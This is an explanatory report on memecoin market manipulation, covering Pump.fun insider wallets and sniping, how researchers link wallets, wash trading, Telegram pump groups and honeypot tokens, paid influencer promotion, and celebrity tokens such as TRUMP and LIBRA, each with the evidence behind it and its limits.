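Pump.fun lists a token's large holders by wallet, so a token can look widely held when one person owns much of it. If a creator spends 10 SOL at launch from one wallet, the token's page shows a single holder with about 27% of the supply. If the creator splits the money evenly between ten wallets that buy one after another, the page shows ten holders with between 2% and 3.5% each. The creator owns the same amount either way, and can sell from all ten wallets together for as much as from one.

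A large insider holding can be cheap to acquire. *MemeTrans* (Hu, Tekin and colleagues, 2026) traces a token whose creator bought 97.5 million units, nearly a tenth of the supply, for about $770. The token graduated, and its price later collapsed as insiders sold.

### Buying in the first seconds

Solana produces a block about every 0.4 seconds and has no public queue of pending transactions, so an outsider has almost no chance of noticing a launch and buying in the same block. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a purchase in the launch block by any wallet other than the creator's as a bundled buy, meaning one the creator arranged in advance. They attribute purchases in the next five blocks, or roughly two seconds, to sniper bots. These programs watch for new tokens and buy them faster than a person could by hand, and their owners need not have any connection with the creator.

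Buying in the same block as a token's first trade does not prove that a wallet belongs to the token's creator. In Pump.fun records from late September 2026, Gafarov found a pool of 85 wallets that usually bought this early, but the tokens came from 2,454 creator addresses. The wallets could belong to a bundling service with many customers, or to someone who runs many creator addresses.

About half of Pump.fun launches attract snipers, according to BeInCrypto, though most of these snipers are probably bots that buy almost anything. In *Exit Liquidity Machines*, Pine Analytics looked only for launches in which the token's creator had sent money to the sniping wallet. It found more than 15,000 in one month, involving over 4,600 sniper wallets. The wallets made more than 15,000 SOL, about 1 SOL per launch, and 87% of the snipes were profitable. In 85% of cases they sold within five minutes. Someone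 who arrived ten minutes after such a launch would have seen a burst of early demand from wallets that had mostly sold already.

Pine Analytics counted only cases with a clear funding link, so it probably undercounted this kind of sniping. The activity clustered in US business hours, which suggests people were starting the programs and not just leaving them to run.

### How researchers link wallets

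Researchers try to find wallets with a common owner by looking for behaviour that separate owners are unlikely to share. Gafarov and Hu and colleagues use several kinds of evidence, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Why it suggests one owner | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | One address supplied the SOL that several new wallets needed | An exchange or payment service was paying its customers |
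| Repeated joint buying | The same wallets keep buying the same new tokens close together | Separate bots follow similar rules |
| Joint signing | Several wallets approved the same transaction | A trading service signs for its users |
| Money gathered to one address | Several wallets send their takings to the same place after selling | The address belongs to an exchange or another service |
| Shared bundle | Someone submitted the wallets' purchases as one package | A service packages orders for several customers |

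Researchers try to remove the obvious false links between wallets. Hu and colleagues ignore shared funding from a centralised exchange. Gafarov doesn't let a wallet with very many trading partners connect two groups.

Wallets with different owners often buy the same tokens, so joint buying alone is weak evidence of common control. When Gafarov linked every pair of wallets that had bought at least three of the same tokens, 94% of the roughly 59,000 linked wallets fell into one cluster. Raising the requirement to twenty shared tokens still put 82% in one cluster. Fast bots buy so many launches that their purchases often overlap, and chains of these overlaps connect nearly all the wallets. Gafarov's method therefore starts from a pair of strongly linked wallets and adds another only if it has links to both.

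One check by Gafarov supports the idea that some links between wallets are real. Among pairs connected by something other than trading, such as shared funding, about 27% bought the same token in the second half of the record, compared with 0.6% of equally active random pairs. But among pairs with the same number of earlier joint purchases, those with the extra link were no more likely to make another joint purchase. The link may mostly identify wallets that trade often and repetitively.

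Payments can also be evidence against a single owner. Gafarov traced money to 24,418 different addresses from one set of 45 fast-buying wallets that had looked like a coordinated team. That pattern looks more like a service paying its users than an operator collecting profits. Gafarov treats every group as a hypothesis about coordination and makes no claim about ownership.

### How much linked wallets hold

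Hu and colleagues applied three of these methods to 41,470 Pump.fun tokens that graduated between December 2024 and March 2025. Linked wallets made up 28% of holders and held 36.5% of the supply. The 36.5% figure combines all the linked wallets in a token, so it may be split among several unconnected owners.

Shared funding alone linked wallets with 28% of the supply. Shared bundles accounted for 16%, and purchases by several wallets in one transaction for 9%, with some overlap. Most of the estimate depends on shared funding, so an unrecognised exchange or payment service could distort it.

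Within 20 minutes of graduation, 60% of these tokens had traded at less than a fifth of their graduation price. Hu and colleagues classed 84% as high-risk, meaning that the token fell below 30% of its graduation price or that a model trained on hand-labelled charts gave a very high probability that someone was managing the price. The first ten buyers of high-risk tokens held 17 percentage points more of the supply than the first ten buyers of low-risk ones.

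Counting linked wallets as one holder also raised the median share of the ten largest holders by 24% in high-risk tokens but only 6% in low-risk ones. This is consistent with insiders hiding large positions. But the high-risk label depends on how the price moved, and a few large holders can crash the price in a small pool whether or not they deceived anyone. The sample also excludes the great majority of launches, which never graduate.

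A large holder can take other traders' money without crashing the price. In one pattern that Hu and colleagues describe, a manipulator sells whenever other people buy, which pushes the price down. When those buyers give up and sell at a loss, the manipulator buys the tokens back. The researchers found such cycles in 599 of the 1,555 tokens they labelled by hand.

### Making demand look real

Wash trading means trading with oneself to fake demand. The 100 SOL round trip described earlier would add nearly 200 SOL to a token's recorded trading volume for about 2 SOL in fees. A buyer who looked only at total volume couldn't tell the fake demand from real interest.

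On Pump.fun, faked trades also advertise a token because each trade pushes its name to the front page, according to Luo and colleagues. "Bump bots" repeatedly buy and sell the same amount, generating many trades while their holdings barely change. Luo and colleagues detect them by comparing the number of these reversals with the change in the wallet's balance. Other bots post comments such as "Bro moon incoming right now" to imitate an excited crowd.

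Hu and colleagues classified 21.4% of the 30.8 million transactions before graduation as wash trades. They counted only transactions that contained both a purchase and a sale, so the figure excludes bump bots that buy and sell in separate transactions. It is also a share of transactions rather than of money, and many of the trades could be tiny.

The price can mislead buyers as well. In an ordinary pool that holds x SOL, spending d SOL multiplies the price by

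(1 + d/x)²

A purchase of 1 SOL raises a token's price by about 2% in a pool with 100 SOL, but quadruples it in a pool with 1 SOL. Mongardini and Mei call the deliberate use of this effect liquidity pool-based price inflation. This tactic can put a token near the top of a list of the day's biggest gainers for very little money.

Mongardini and Mei collected 34,988 memecoins, nearly all on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Solana or Base (a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum). They looked for manipulation in the 707 whose price had more than doubled in three months, and found signs of it in 82.6%. In the later conference version of their paper, the figure is 82.89%, a difference of about two tokens.

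That percentage is a poor guide to memecoins as a whole, because Mongardini and Mei chose the 707 tokens for their price rises, and one of the practices they were looking for raises prices. They also counted concentrated ownership as a sign of manipulation, though it can be innocent. The result is still a good reason to distrust a spectacular price rise, since most of the best performers had at least one warning sign.

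Among the high-return tokens that suffered a pump-and-dump or rug pull, 62.9% had earlier shown wash trading or price inflation. The share was 86.67% among exploited tokens that price-tracking sites had delisted. Mongardini and Mei argue that operators fake activity to meet these sites' listing requirements, then use the publicity to find buyers.

*Meme Coin Factories* (Szwajcok et al., 2026) found a similar mix of methods on Pump.fun. According to Gafarov's summary, the study identifies wash trading, hidden creator addresses, coordinated selling, copycat coins and social media manipulation, and describes a market for software that carries them out. Two wallets that behave alike may therefore belong to unrelated people who bought the same software.

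### What early-buyer groups gain

Gafarov identified 23,710 groups in the September record, but 43% of them consist of a single wallet. Most of these wallets belong to creators who launch token after token, and they provide no evidence about coordination between wallets.

Gafarov credited each token to the group whose involvement was recognisable first, and the top 1% of groups accounted for 43% of the credited tokens. Repeat creators also contributed heavily to this concentration, since only 26% of the credited tokens came from groups of two or more wallets.

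The better evidence on coordinated buying comes from 51,912 tokens that at least two known group members bought in the first minute. Gafarov had identified these members from trading before the token existed, so doing well on that token could not get a trader counted as a member. Members bought about 11 seconds after launch on average, roughly four seconds before the other early buyers.

Gafarov then compared the members with an equal number of other early buyers of the same token, matched by the time and size of their purchases. The table gives each group's combined result in SOL, averaged across tokens.

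| Measure | Group members | Matched early buyers | Buyers after the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from sales minus money spent | +0.21 | +0.04 | −2.34 |
| The same, plus an estimated value for unsold tokens | +0.23 | +0.07 | −2.16 |
| Profit on the tokens they sold | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.18 |

The members' advantage over the matched buyers was 0.17 SOL per token (95% interval 0.12 to 0.23), or about $17 at late October 2026 prices. Over 51,912 tokens, that comes to about 8,800 SOL, or about $900,000, in less than four days, shared among many separate groups. Members took out more than they put in on 57% of the tokens, compared with 44% for the matched buyers.

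The late buyers were down 2.34 SOL per token in cash, but this was not yet a realised loss because they still held tokens, and they had made a small profit on the ones they sold. The estimated value of the unsold tokens would cover very little of the shortfall, and even that estimate is generous because it assumes each wallet could sell without anyone else selling at the same time.

The groups' members gained 0.21 SOL, less than a tenth of the 2.34 SOL that late buyers were missing. Much of the rest went to other early buyers, creators and fees, and some of it was still on the curve.

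### Do the groups move the price?

At first, the tokens with group members seemed to follow a pump-and-dump pattern. After the first minute, 8.8% of them at least doubled in price, compared with 2.8% of Gafarov's control tokens. The tokens with group members also fell faster after their peak.

But these tokens were already much busier than most others in their first minute, and many had no comparable control. When Gafarov matched the tokens on this early activity and dropped those without a match, 2.7% of the group tokens doubled, against 2.1% of the controls. Chance could easily explain a gap this small, and the difference in how fast prices fell also disappeared.

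The groups may therefore just be good at finding tokens that are already attracting a crowd. But the stricter comparison could hide a real effect, because it adjusts for early activity that includes the groups' own purchases. It also leaves out almost two thirds of the group tokens, including many of the busiest.

The evidence of an effect is stronger for one large team. Its 126 wallets bought about 95 new tokens an hour, around 5% of all launches, and took out 1,629 SOL more than they spent. Of the team's tokens, 53% had at some point attracted at least 20 SOL from traders, compared with 21% of tokens that had looked similar just before the team bought. But the team's tokens were barely more likely to graduate, which would fit a strategy of pushing up a promising token's price and selling early.

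The team may also have known things the ledger doesn't record, such as which tokens were about to get attention on social media. Gafarov found no sign that the team was working with the tokens' creators. Only 0.03% of the creators had exchanged SOL with the team's wallets, about the same share as among creators of comparable tokens that no such team had bought.

### Trying to profit by following them

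Some traders use copy trading, in which software automatically repeats a chosen wallet's trades. Luo and colleagues explain that manipulators can exploit this by building a profitable record in one wallet and then selling to its copiers from other wallets.

Gafarov tested whether an outsider could make money by buying as soon as a known group appeared. The simulated follower spent 0.05 SOL on each token, after a delay of one to five seconds. Gafarov chose the selling rules using the first 70% of the signals and tested them on the rest. The follower lost money in all 32 versions of the test, with average losses of 4% to 11% per trade. Buying tokens at random did about as badly.

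The group's purchases had already raised the price by the time the follower could act. Even a one-second delay led to a loss, and longer delays generally led to larger losses. Someone with faster equipment might still profit, but the simulation can't test this because it measures time only in whole seconds.

The same data can look more encouraging when most trades are left out. One version of Gafarov's simulation turned 1 SOL into 1.20, but it excluded most trades because it couldn't establish a selling price for them. Another version turned 1 SOL into 0.50, and it could price nearly all the trades because it included the follower's own deposit in the money on the curve.

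Luo and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating an average return of 3% per memecoin from copying wallets chosen by a system of language-model agents. The system assessed each wallet's record as well as the token and the timing, so it was more selective than a rule that follows every known group. But the 3% is also an estimate from past trades, and it leaves little room for error in the assumed costs.

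*Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (Gafarov, November 2026) examines how much a follower could have made by knowing the right teams of token creators in advance. It covers ten periods between April 2024 and September 2026, eight of which had a team that qualified. In each of those eight, an account that started with 1 SOL ended with between 1.10 and 11.32 SOL if the selling points were chosen in hindsight. In three of them, the account held no more than 1 SOL in cash, so the apparent gain depended on tokens it hadn't sold.

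Gafarov then allowed the follower to recognise a team only from launches that had already finished. Following ten of the 19 teams still produced a gain on paper, though Gafarov had defined the teams using funding links from the whole period. The other nine could be recognised only after their last launch.

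## Pump groups on Telegram and Discord

Pump groups are channels on the messaging services Telegram and Discord where organisers tell thousands of people which coin to buy and exactly when. They are much easier to follow than a team of Pump.fun wallets, because an observer of such a team must first work out which wallets belong to it. Much of the early research on crypto pump-and-dumps concerns pump groups, because anyone could join them and read the time-stamped messages.

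### How an announced pump runs

The classic version used a coin already listed on a centralised exchange, usually a coin that few people traded. *The Doge of Wall Street* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2021) found that, for just over half of the coins it could check, less than $10,000 had changed hands in the day before the pump. The organisers quietly bought some of the coin and announced an exchange and a starting time, but kept the coin's name secret. At the set time they posted the name, often as an image that was hard for trading bots to read.

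A centralised exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Members rushing to buy accept whatever sellers are asking, starting with the cheapest offers. As those run out, the price climbs to the next ones, some of which may be the organisers' own. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, conclude that the members' purchases probably cause most of the rise, whereas in older theories of this kind of manipulation, the manipulators had to push the price up with their own money.

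Organisers also urge members to hold the coin and promote it elsewhere, so that outsiders will buy it from them. La Morgia and colleagues found pump groups spreading invented news, including a claim that Nvidia had invested $50 million in a coin called Gridcoin.

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2019) traces one pump trade by trade. On November 14, 2018, at least four Telegram channels pumped BVB, an abandoned coin for fans of the football club Borussia Dortmund. The price more than tripled, peaking 18 seconds after the first channel named the coin. The slowest channel posted the name 19 seconds after the first, so members who relied on it had already missed the rise. Three and a half minutes into the pump, the price was lower than at the start. The pump involved only 322 trades, although the largest channel had 12,333 members.

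### Paying to hear the name first

Many groups tell some members the coin's name early. Big Pump Signal, which had more than 200,000 Telegram members at its peak in January 2018, gave the name one second early to members who recruited five people and ten seconds early to those who recruited 250. Other groups sold VIP membership for 0.01 to 0.1 bitcoin, or about $310 to $3,100 in January 2021.

Li, Shin and Wang find that, on average, people can profit only if they buy in the first 20 or 30 seconds and sell quickly. A ten-second head start is therefore a big advantage. But even the VIPs buy after the organisers, and prices on centralised exchanges had typically risen by about 5% before the announcement.

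VIPs also compete with each other. When Big Pump Signal pumped a coin called OAX, La Morgia and colleagues saw one burst of buying worth about 65 bitcoin and another, two seconds later, worth about 26. They attribute the first burst to VIPs and the second to ordinary members. If so, the ordinary members spent far too little to buy out the VIPs, even at cost. The VIPs had to sell to outsiders or sell before other VIPs did. During the first burst, someone sold more than 4 bitcoin's worth of OAX at 41% above the starting price. La Morgia and colleagues think the organisers had probably placed this order in advance.

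### The first measurements

Early studies showed that pumps were routine. For *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes*, Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues (2019) joined all the relevant Telegram and Discord groups they could identify. Over about six months in 2018, they counted 3,767 pump signals on Telegram and 1,051 on Discord. They found that pumps raised prices most for small, little-traded coins.

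There may have been fewer separate pumps, because several channels can announce the same one. Li, Shin and Wang collected 3,412 announcements for centralised exchanges from 2017 and 2018 and found 1,747 distinct pumps. They also object that Hamrick and colleagues inferred each pump's timing from a large price change, which may exaggerate the effect of pumps on prices.

Xu and Livshits found 412 pumps between June 2018 and February 2019 and had enough price data to estimate the organisers' profits on 348. They put the total at about 200 bitcoin, or $1.1 million, which is a little over $3,000 per pump and a return of 18%. The exchanges' data did not identify traders, so the estimate assumes that organisers bought just before each pump and sold everything while the price was rising.

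Li, Shin and Wang also estimate an 18% return for insiders, based on 500 pumps, but put the profit at about one bitcoin per pump, then worth around $10,000. The choice of exchanges may explain much of the difference in profit. About half of the pumps in Xu and Livshits's estimate were on Cryptopia, a small exchange that Li, Shin and Wang left out. In the later study, 51 pumps on Binance, a much larger exchange, produced three quarters of the estimated profit.

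### From exchanges to pools

Exchanges can make it harder for groups to run pumps. In November 2017, Bittrex warned that it would ban users who took part in them. Bittrex had hosted 42 of the 54 earlier pumps in La Morgia and colleagues' records, but it hosted only 48 of the next 817, as the groups continued on other exchanges.

Exchanges also have a reason to tolerate pumps, because they collect fees on the extra trading. The Russian exchange YoBit organised three pumps itself in October 2018. The price of the first target, Putin Coin, rose about fifteenfold.

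Li, Shin and Wang used these two decisions to study the effect on other investors. After Bittrex's ban, coins listed there gained 6% to 15% relative to other coins. After YoBit announced its first pump, coins listed there lost 12% to 16%. This suggests that ordinary investors prefer exchanges without pumps, but each result comes from a single exchange, so something else could have affected the prices.

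By 2021 many groups were using PancakeSwap, a decentralised exchange on BNB Smart Chain. Li, Shin and Wang found 1,496 pumps there between September 2020 and December 2021. They found none on Uniswap, where the network fee for a trade averaged more than $38 in 2021, compared with about $0.50 on PancakeSwap. Insiders on PancakeSwap earned an average return of 152%, but only about $1,300 per pump, because the coins were much smaller.

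Exchange bans may have encouraged pump groups to move to PancakeSwap, but its low costs would have attracted them anyway. PancakeSwap also let organisers create a token for a pump and write its rules themselves.

### Channels that promote honeypots

Many organisers used this freedom to trap their own members. In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) collected 3,677 pumps announced on 83 Telegram channels between May 2021 and January 2025, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. For each one, they simulated buying the token just after the announcement and then selling it. In 2,629 cases (71.5%), the token was a honeypot: the simulated buyer could not sell or lost more than 90% to a fee. Of the pumps that passed this test, 94.5% were before June 2022. After that, almost all the tokens these channels promoted were honeypots.

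In one such scheme, a Telegram channel announced a token called VAULT on October 11, 2022, and 33 wallets quickly spent a total of about $1,589 on it. They received no tokens, because the code delivered them only to wallets the creator had approved. The approved wallets then bought heavily and sold about 15 minutes later, so the price chart looked like that of an ordinary pump-and-dump.

The channel advertised a 2,000% gain and deleted the token's address, supposedly to protect latecomers, but the deletion also made it hard for new members to check what had happened. The creator emptied the pool the same day and put the money into another honeypot, which the same channel promoted. Cernera and colleagues linked 27 such schemes over 45 days, with a combined profit of $80,069.

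The evidence does not prove that the people who ran the channels also created the tokens. But 91% of the honeypots were less than 48 hours old when a channel announced them, and several channels repeatedly promoted tokens from the same few addresses. This would be hard to explain without some cooperation between the channel operators and the token creators.

The test can also miss honeypots whose creators block each buyer after the purchase, so some of the apparently genuine pumps may have been honeypots. The 71.5% figure comes from channels the researchers found mainly through keyword searches, and it may not hold for pump groups on other blockchains.

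### How the money divides

Because these trades were on-chain, Cernera and colleagues could calculate who gained. In the table, "early buyers" bought during the week before the announcement and sold during the pump. "Late buyers" bought after the announcement.

| Participants | Share with a gain | Average gain | Average loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pumps: early buyers | 60.4% | $481 | $225 | +$2.4 million |
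| Genuine pumps: late buyers | 13.4% | $351 | $138 | −$13.6 million |
| Honeypots: creator and approved wallets | 99.3% | $2,721 | $10 | +$7.1 million |
| Honeypots: everyone else | 13.7% | $13 | $111 | −$7.1 million |

In the honeypots, the creators' gains almost exactly match everyone else's losses. In the genuine pumps, late buyers lost about $11 million more than early buyers gained. The table leaves out people who had owned the token for more than a week, and some of the difference probably went to those who sold during the pump. The calculation also appears to count only money spent and received, so it would miss the value of any tokens that late buyers kept.

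Cernera and colleagues compare the $2,721 from honeypots with the $481 from genuine pumps and conclude that honeypots are far more profitable for organisers. But the first figure combines all of a creator's wallets in one scheme, while the second is for a single early buyer's wallet. Together, early buyers netted about $2,300 per genuine pump. Organisers' share of that is unknown, so the real difference could be much smaller. The evidence that honeypots are more reliable is stronger, since creators lost money on only 18 of 2,629 schemes, whereas about 40% of early buyers in genuine pumps lost money.

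### Why people join

Even in the genuine pumps, late buyers had an expected loss of about $73 each time. They had roughly a one in seven chance of a gain, which averaged $351, and otherwise lost $138 on average.

*A New Wolf in Town?* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2023) examines why people join pumps that will probably lose them money, even when organisers openly say what they are doing. It covers 355 pumps over six months and finds support for two explanations. Some members are overconfident and expect to sell faster than the others. Some enjoy the gamble and accept a likely loss for a small chance of a large gain, as lottery players do.

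Li, Shin and Wang tested this more directly with records of individual wallets on PancakeSwap. People who had done better in earlier pumps were more likely to join another and then lost more money, which suggests they had mistaken luck for skill.

Organisers encourage that mistake. Xu and Livshits note that after a pump they usually post only the starting price and the peak, as if members could have bought at one and sold at the other. The explanations also apply less well to honeypots, since someone who expects to sell before the other members doesn't know that selling is impossible.

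### Predicting pumps and tracing organisers

Researchers have tried to detect pumps from the rush of orders at the start. La Morgia and colleagues built a system that recognised a pump within 25 seconds with few errors. A warning at that point could still keep outsiders from buying, but in the BVB case it would have come seven seconds after the peak.

Organisers can also reveal a planned pump by buying the coin before the announcement. Xu and Livshits used price and volume movements, along with other information about each coin, to predict which of roughly 300 coins a group would choose on Cryptopia, an exchange that closed in May 2019. On past data, a trading strategy based on their predictions returned 60% over eleven weeks, though only for small investments. Bolz, Patsias and colleagues (2024) later tested a similar idea on the exchange Poloniex in *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection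 of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes*. Their model ranked the target coin in the top five of 50 in 24 of 43 pumps, compared with about four expected from random guessing.

Pumps are harder to detect when nobody announces them openly. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up!* (Moura, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) searched 20 million messages sent between July 2021 and July 2022 in 14,499 public Telegram channels, without first selecting known pump groups. It found 9,799 unusual bursts of messages about a coin. Only 120 coincided with a clear price jump that the wider market didn't explain, and 47 of those looked like pump-and-dumps.

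In these 47 cases, the typical message appeared 4.3 minutes before the price peaked. In the other 73, it appeared 14.5 minutes after the peak, as though people were reacting to the news. The wording of the messages did not distinguish the two groups. But Moura and colleagues classified an event as a pump-and-dump if most of the price rise reversed or trading quickly dried up, so the 47 could include cases of honest excitement that faded. The $234.8 million they report for these events is the total value of trading, which is much larger than anyone's profit.

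*PERSEUS* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify the organisers from the order in which channels post. If one channel regularly recommends a coin shortly before the same set of other channels, it is probably their source. The system labelled 438 channels and accounts as "masterminds" between February and October 2024. In earlier tests, 80% of those it flagged matched the researchers' own labels, and it found 71% of the masterminds they had labelled. It failed in a case where all the channels posted at once.

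These messages give target prices instead of a starting time, and many are hard to distinguish from ordinary trading tips. One of the paper's examples recommends betting that a coin's price will fall. Bitcoin had the most masterminds, but a Telegram channel is very unlikely to move its price. Fu and colleagues' tool may therefore be better at finding where tips start than at finding manipulators.

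### Launches without an announcement

On Pump.fun, a team can buy a new token without telling anyone, so researchers have no message that confirms a pump or shows when it began. The methods for predicting a group's target don't work there either, because they rely on a list of existing coins and each coin's trading history, which a new token lacks. The research on why people join is also of limited use, since someone who buys a memecoin may not know that a pump is under way.

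The advantage of buying early does carry over. The simulated follower in Gafarov's test, like members of the slowest BVB channel, received the signal after the price had moved.

Pump groups also have to keep replacing members who leave. Xu and Livshits found that more than half of the 315 surviving pump channels they checked had been silent for a month. They suggest that members leave after losing money a few times, which makes the next pump weaker, so organisers abandon the channel and recruit newcomers to another. A team on Pump.fun has less need to keep anyone's trust, because the site shows the team's tokens to strangers.

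## Paid promotion and tokens launched by famous people

A listing on Pump.fun's website attracts very few strangers to most tokens. An operator who wants a bigger audience usually has to rely on someone who already has one.

### What promoters get paid

People in crypto call these promoters key opinion leaders, or KOLs. *Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of their motives and methods, notes that they work in loosely regulated markets where many participants use pseudonyms and nobody can reverse a transaction. A follower who buys on a tip therefore can't undo the purchase and may not know who gave the tip.

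A token's makers can pay a promoter in cash, in free tokens or with the chance to buy before the public does. A promoter paid in cash earns the same whether or not followers buy, but free tokens are worth something only if somebody buys them.

Suppose the founder in the earlier example, with a pool of 100 SOL and 1,000,000 tokens, gives a promoter another 100,000 tokens. If the promoter sold them immediately, they would bring in about 9 SOL. If the promoter first persuades followers to spend 100 SOL on the token, the same tokens bring in about 33 SOL. The followers could then sell everything they had bought for about 76 SOL, losing 24 SOL, which is exactly the extra amount the promoter made by recommending the token before selling.

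Early access works similarly, except that the promoter risks some money. The founder needs no cash for either arrangement, but a promoter who sells takes SOL that the founder might otherwise have taken.

Undisclosed payment matters because followers assume that someone who knows the market looked at many tokens and picked this one. If the token's makers hired the promoter, the recommendation is much weaker evidence that the token is a good choice. When the promoter is paid in tokens, followers also don't know that the person urging them to buy is waiting to sell.

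Promoters may label a post as an ad without disclosing how much they were paid. Kim Kardashian put "#ad" on a 2021 Instagram post about a token called EMAX but didn't say she had received $250,000 for the post. In 2022 she paid $1.26 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

Many promoters don't even label their posts as advertising. In September 2025 ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces crypto payments, published a leaked price list for more than 200 influencers, along with their wallet addresses. By his count, over 160 accounts had accepted the deal and fewer than five had marked their posts as advertising. This was one campaign, and other projects may have hired promoters who were more careful about labelling. But the wallet addresses make the list better evidence than the usual accusations, because anyone can look for the payments on-chain.

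### What happens to the price

A famous person can move a price without being paid. Blockchain Research Lab's *The "Musk Effect"* (2022) describes a study of 47 occasions when Elon Musk's Twitter activity related to crypto. Returns and trading volumes were abnormally high shortly afterwards. Endorsements also seem to help new projects. According to *PoliFi Tokens and the Trump Effect* (2025), White and Wilkoff found that celebrity endorsements helped projects meet higher fundraising goals in public token sales.

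The best evidence on what followers earn comes from *The Crypto-influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 36,000 tweets from 180 of the most prominent crypto influencers. The tweets covered more than 1,600 assets over the two years to December 2022. Returns averaged 1.83% on the first day, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. Over longer periods they were negative, with a fall of nearly 7% within a month, according to CryptoRank.

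If that 7% is measured from the price before the tweet, someone who bought at the end of the first day had lost almost 9% a month later. Merkley told the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, that the early gains are consistent with influencers getting investors' attention. The price rise was larger for smaller coins and when the influencers described themselves as experts. Claiming expertise therefore seems to attract buyers without making the advice profitable.

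Promotion could raise a new token's price by far more than 1.83%, because most of these influencers were discussing coins that already had a market. A new token has a small liquidity pool, so its price is much more sensitive to purchases. A promoter whose followers make no visible difference to an established coin could multiply the price of a new one.

The study covers recommendations in general, and outsiders can't tell which ones someone paid for. Its pattern of a rise and then a fall would fit a pump-and-dump, but it would also fit influencers who honestly liked coins that were already fashionable. Merkley and colleagues don't treat the pattern as proof of manipulation.

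Operators can also fake the audience's enthusiasm, so likes and shares on a promoter's posts are weak evidence that many people agree. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* covers a study of posts from each token's first month. The token with the most buzz was krypto, the currency of a game called Kryptobellion. It was up by as much as 49% after two months, but its returns then turned negative. The researchers suspected that bots had been liking and sharing any tweet about it.

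### Save the Kids

Save the Kids, a token that went on sale on PancakeSwap on June 5, 2021, made influencer promotion notorious. Its makers said that part of every transaction fee would go to charity. Several well-known YouTubers, including members of the gaming group FaZe Clan, promoted it to largely teenage audiences.

The token started at about two cents and almost immediately fell below half a cent. By early July it had lost 93% of its starting price.

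Buyers thought they were protected against this. The project's website said that anyone with more than 0.5% of the supply could sell only a fifth of their holding every 24 hours. But when the token went live, the waiting time in the code was 60 seconds, so a large holder could sell out in a few minutes instead of several days. A buyer would have had to read the code to notice the change.

Stephen Findeisen, who investigates scams on YouTube as Coffeezilla, traced the promoters' wallets. He concluded that FaZe member Frazier Khattri, known as Kay, had sold nearly all his tokens for an estimated $80,000, and that two other members had sold one third and two thirds of theirs, respectively. Findeisen named Khattri as one of the scheme's main architects and alleged that another YouTuber had ordered the change to the waiting time.

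Khattri denied involvement in a scam. He said he had believed in the charity, had lost $37,000 himself and would repay as many buyers as he could. FaZe Clan said its management had not known about the promotion. It expelled Khattri and suspended three others, then reinstated one of them after it emerged that he hadn't sold.

That last detail shows why on-chain records are useful in disputes over promotion. All the promoters gave their followers much the same message, and only their wallets show which one didn't sell. But the records can't show what any of them believed when they posted, or who wrote the plan.

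The project said it had donated more than $80,000 to a charity run by the exchange Binance, but Binance replied that it did not accept donations from campaigns of that kind.

### Four tokens with famous names

A group of organisers recruited promoters for the Save the Kids token. A celebrity token instead carries the famous person's own name, or at least is launched from that person's account. The four best-known cases occurred within an eleven-week period.

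Most of the figures come from wallet tracing by the analytics firms Bubblemaps, Chainalysis and Nansen, and by Lookonchain, an X account that follows large trades. The Financial Times did its own tracing for one of the tokens.

| Token | Launch | Insiders' share of the supply | Reported takings | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | December 4, 2024 | Over 80%, including snipers (Bubblemaps) | $3 million by insiders (Bubblemaps) | $151,000 claimed by the first 12 people to sue |
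| TRUMP | January 17, 2025 | 80% (the issuers' own terms) | $320 million in trading fees by May 2025 (Chainalysis) | $2 billion by early February 2025 (Chainalysis) |
| MELANIA | January 19, 2025 | 89% in one wallet at launch (Bubblemaps) | About $100 million by 24 early wallets (Financial Times) | – |
| LIBRA | February 14, 2025 | 70% | $107 million by wallets linked to the team (Lookonchain) | $251 million (Nansen) |

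The takings are hard to compare because they cover fees in one case and trading profits in others. Holding a large share of the supply at launch also doesn't mean selling that much, since some of the tokens may be locked or set aside to give away.

### HAWK

Haliey Welch became famous in 2024 through a viral street interview. Her token lost more than 90% of its peak value within hours of launch.

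Welch posted that her team hadn't sold any tokens or given any to promoters, and had tried to deter snipers with high fees. Her statement and Bubblemaps' figure of $3 million could both be true, because some people had bought HAWK in a private sale before the launch. An analyst could count these buyers as insiders even if they weren't on her team.

That month, buyers sued the companies and people behind the launch, but their original complaint did not name Welch as a defendant. In March 2025 her lawyer said the SEC had closed its investigation without making findings against her.

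### TRUMP and MELANIA

Donald Trump announced his token on a Friday night, three days before his inauguration. Buyers could trade 200 million tokens immediately. Two companies, one affiliated with the Trump Organization, kept the other 800 million, to be released over three years.

By Sunday the price was about $75, which made the tokens on the market worth $15 billion on paper and the issuers' 800 million tokens worth another $60 billion.

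The issuers had supplied much of the trading pool, so they collected a fee on both purchases and sales. They could earn money even as the price fell, without selling any of their locked tokens. Chainalysis estimated these fees at $320 million by May 2025.

Chainalysis also calculated that about 813,000 wallets had lost a total of $2 billion in the first three weeks, an average of roughly $2,500 each, although a few very large losses may pull the average up. In May, it counted 58 wallets that had each gained more than $10 million, for a total of $1.1 billion.

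On their website, the issuers describe TRUMP as a way to express support for the president and say it is not meant as an investment. The White House has said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. Critics object that anyone, including a foreign businessman who wants something from the government, could enrich the president's family by trading the token.

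In April 2025 the issuers of Trump's memecoin offered its 220 largest holders a dinner with him, and the price rose by more than 50%. Some buyers evidently wanted more than a way to show support. A famous person can apparently create new demand for an existing token by offering buyers access to themselves, which the maker of an ordinary memecoin can't do.

TRUMP also doesn't fit the definition of a rug pull well, because the issuers announced their 80% share in advance and didn't abandon the token. Its buyers still did poorly, with the price more than 90% below its peak by late 2025. Under the published schedule, the issuers' tokens will continue to reach the market until January 2028.

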